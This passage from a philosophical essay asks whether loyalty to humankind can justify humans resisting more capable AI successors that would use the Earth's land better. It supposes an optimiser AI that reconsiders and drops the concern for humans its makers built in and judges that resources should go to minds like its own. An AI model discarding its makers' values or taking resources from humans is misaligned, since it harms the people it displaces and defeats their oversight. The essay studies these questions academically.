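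| Successor that plans its life | Others of its kind may favour it | Everyone owes it the status of a person |
| Dog | Other dogs might favour it, if dogs acted on reasons | No extra status, unless possible enhancement counts |

Modal personism gives the ten humans no advantage over successors, because both are persons once the successors exist. The view only raises the status of some humans who are not persons, and it might also raise the status of some machines. If engineers stopped developing an AI that could already feel, shortly before it became self-conscious, that AI too could have been a person.

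### What a permission to favour one's own would do

A cosmopolitan can accept a general permission to favour one's own kind without changing how she ranks outcomes. She can agree that the world with a thousand successors is better and still say that the ten humans may resist, just as a mother can agree that a stranger's child matters as much as hers and still save her own. She can still hold that a given amount of joy counts the same in everyone, as long as she rejects the claim that everyone must always bring about the most valuable outcome. She has to add the permission as a separate premise, because valuing joy and growth doesn't imply it, but it applies to every kind, including the successors.

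This view establishes what the ten humans may do but gives the optimiser no reason to let them do it. Williams's own theory of reasons makes the problem clearer. Grau explains that, for Williams, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't love their children would then have no reason to care for them. Grau answers that reflection and imagination can lead people to care about many things they didn't care about before. That may well be true of parents, but an agent that wants only joy and growth could deliberate perfectly and find nothing in its motivations that leads to caring about humans in particular.

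A general permission to favour one's own also belongs to the successors, and the strongest gain most from it. If each successor counts other successors' welfare double, the welfare of a thousand successors comes to 2,000 a year against the humans' 10.

One could limit the permission so that it does not cover harming others. A father may pull his daughter out of the water before a stranger's son, but he may not throw the boy out of the lifeboat to make room for her. Successors could then be as loyal to one another as they liked and still have to leave the farmland alone. But the protection would come from the rule against harming people, which protects the ten humans without any appeal to loyalty. The limit also applies to humans. Loyalty could justify declining to build successors, or spending their money on human children, but not destroying successors who already exist and threaten nobody.

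Loyalty can justify more before the optimiser exists, while humans are still choosing its values. If people may favour humanity, they may give the optimiser a special concern for humans, much as parents may leave their house to their children. The optimiser would then have a reason to spare humans even on Williams's theory, because this concern would be among its original motivations. Loyalty justifies people in adding the concern, but it might not persuade the optimiser to keep it. An AI that later reconsidered its values could accept that its makers were entitled to favour their own species, yet see no reason to favour humans itself.

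Authors who rely on loyalty must also explain why it should cover all humans and only humans. Nozick's principle mentions species, but most people feel more strongly about their families and countries than about humanity. A clause written out of loyalty could protect a billion people in one country and leave the other seven billion to the optimiser. Ruling that out requires a principle about what we owe people outside our own group, and such a principle may cover more than humans.

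### Judging a case in which we have an interest

Humans who look for a reason to protect humanity hope to find one. Suppose that people would accept a sound argument for protecting humanity nine times out of ten, and an unsound one six times out of ten because they like its conclusion. If the argument had a 50 per cent chance of being sound beforehand, learning that people accept it would raise that chance only to 60 per cent. A judge with nothing at stake might accept sound arguments just as often but unsound ones only one time in ten, and her agreement would raise the chance to 90 per cent.

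The suspicion is a reason to trust our conviction less and check the premises more carefully, but it doesn't refute any of them. It also applies to the other side. An engineer may like the thought of having created humanity's successors, and a philosopher may enjoy reaching conclusions that shock other people. An AI that decides the land should go to minds like its own would not be a disinterested judge either. Williams escapes part of the charge because he doesn't claim to derive loyalty to humans from neutral premises, so nobody can accuse him of inventing a derivation to suit himself.

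The reversal test is a better check than guessing at motives. Suppose human settlers could make better use of a valley than its inhabitants, who refuse to leave. Anyone who thinks everyone may favour their own must accept that the inhabitants do nothing wrong by resisting, and most of us can probably agree.

She must then say what the settlers should do. If they may take the valley because they are entitled to put humans first, successors may take the Earth because they are entitled to put their own kind first. If the settlers must leave the valley alone, they have a duty to strangers of another species, and that duty can't come from loyalty to humans. She could also say that she sides with the humans in both cases, whoever was there first, which is consistent and which Williams might not have minded. He thought it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who proposed to eat us, and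 he quoted the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner on an attacking tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." But Stirner wasn't trying to persuade the tiger, and he granted that it was in the right too.
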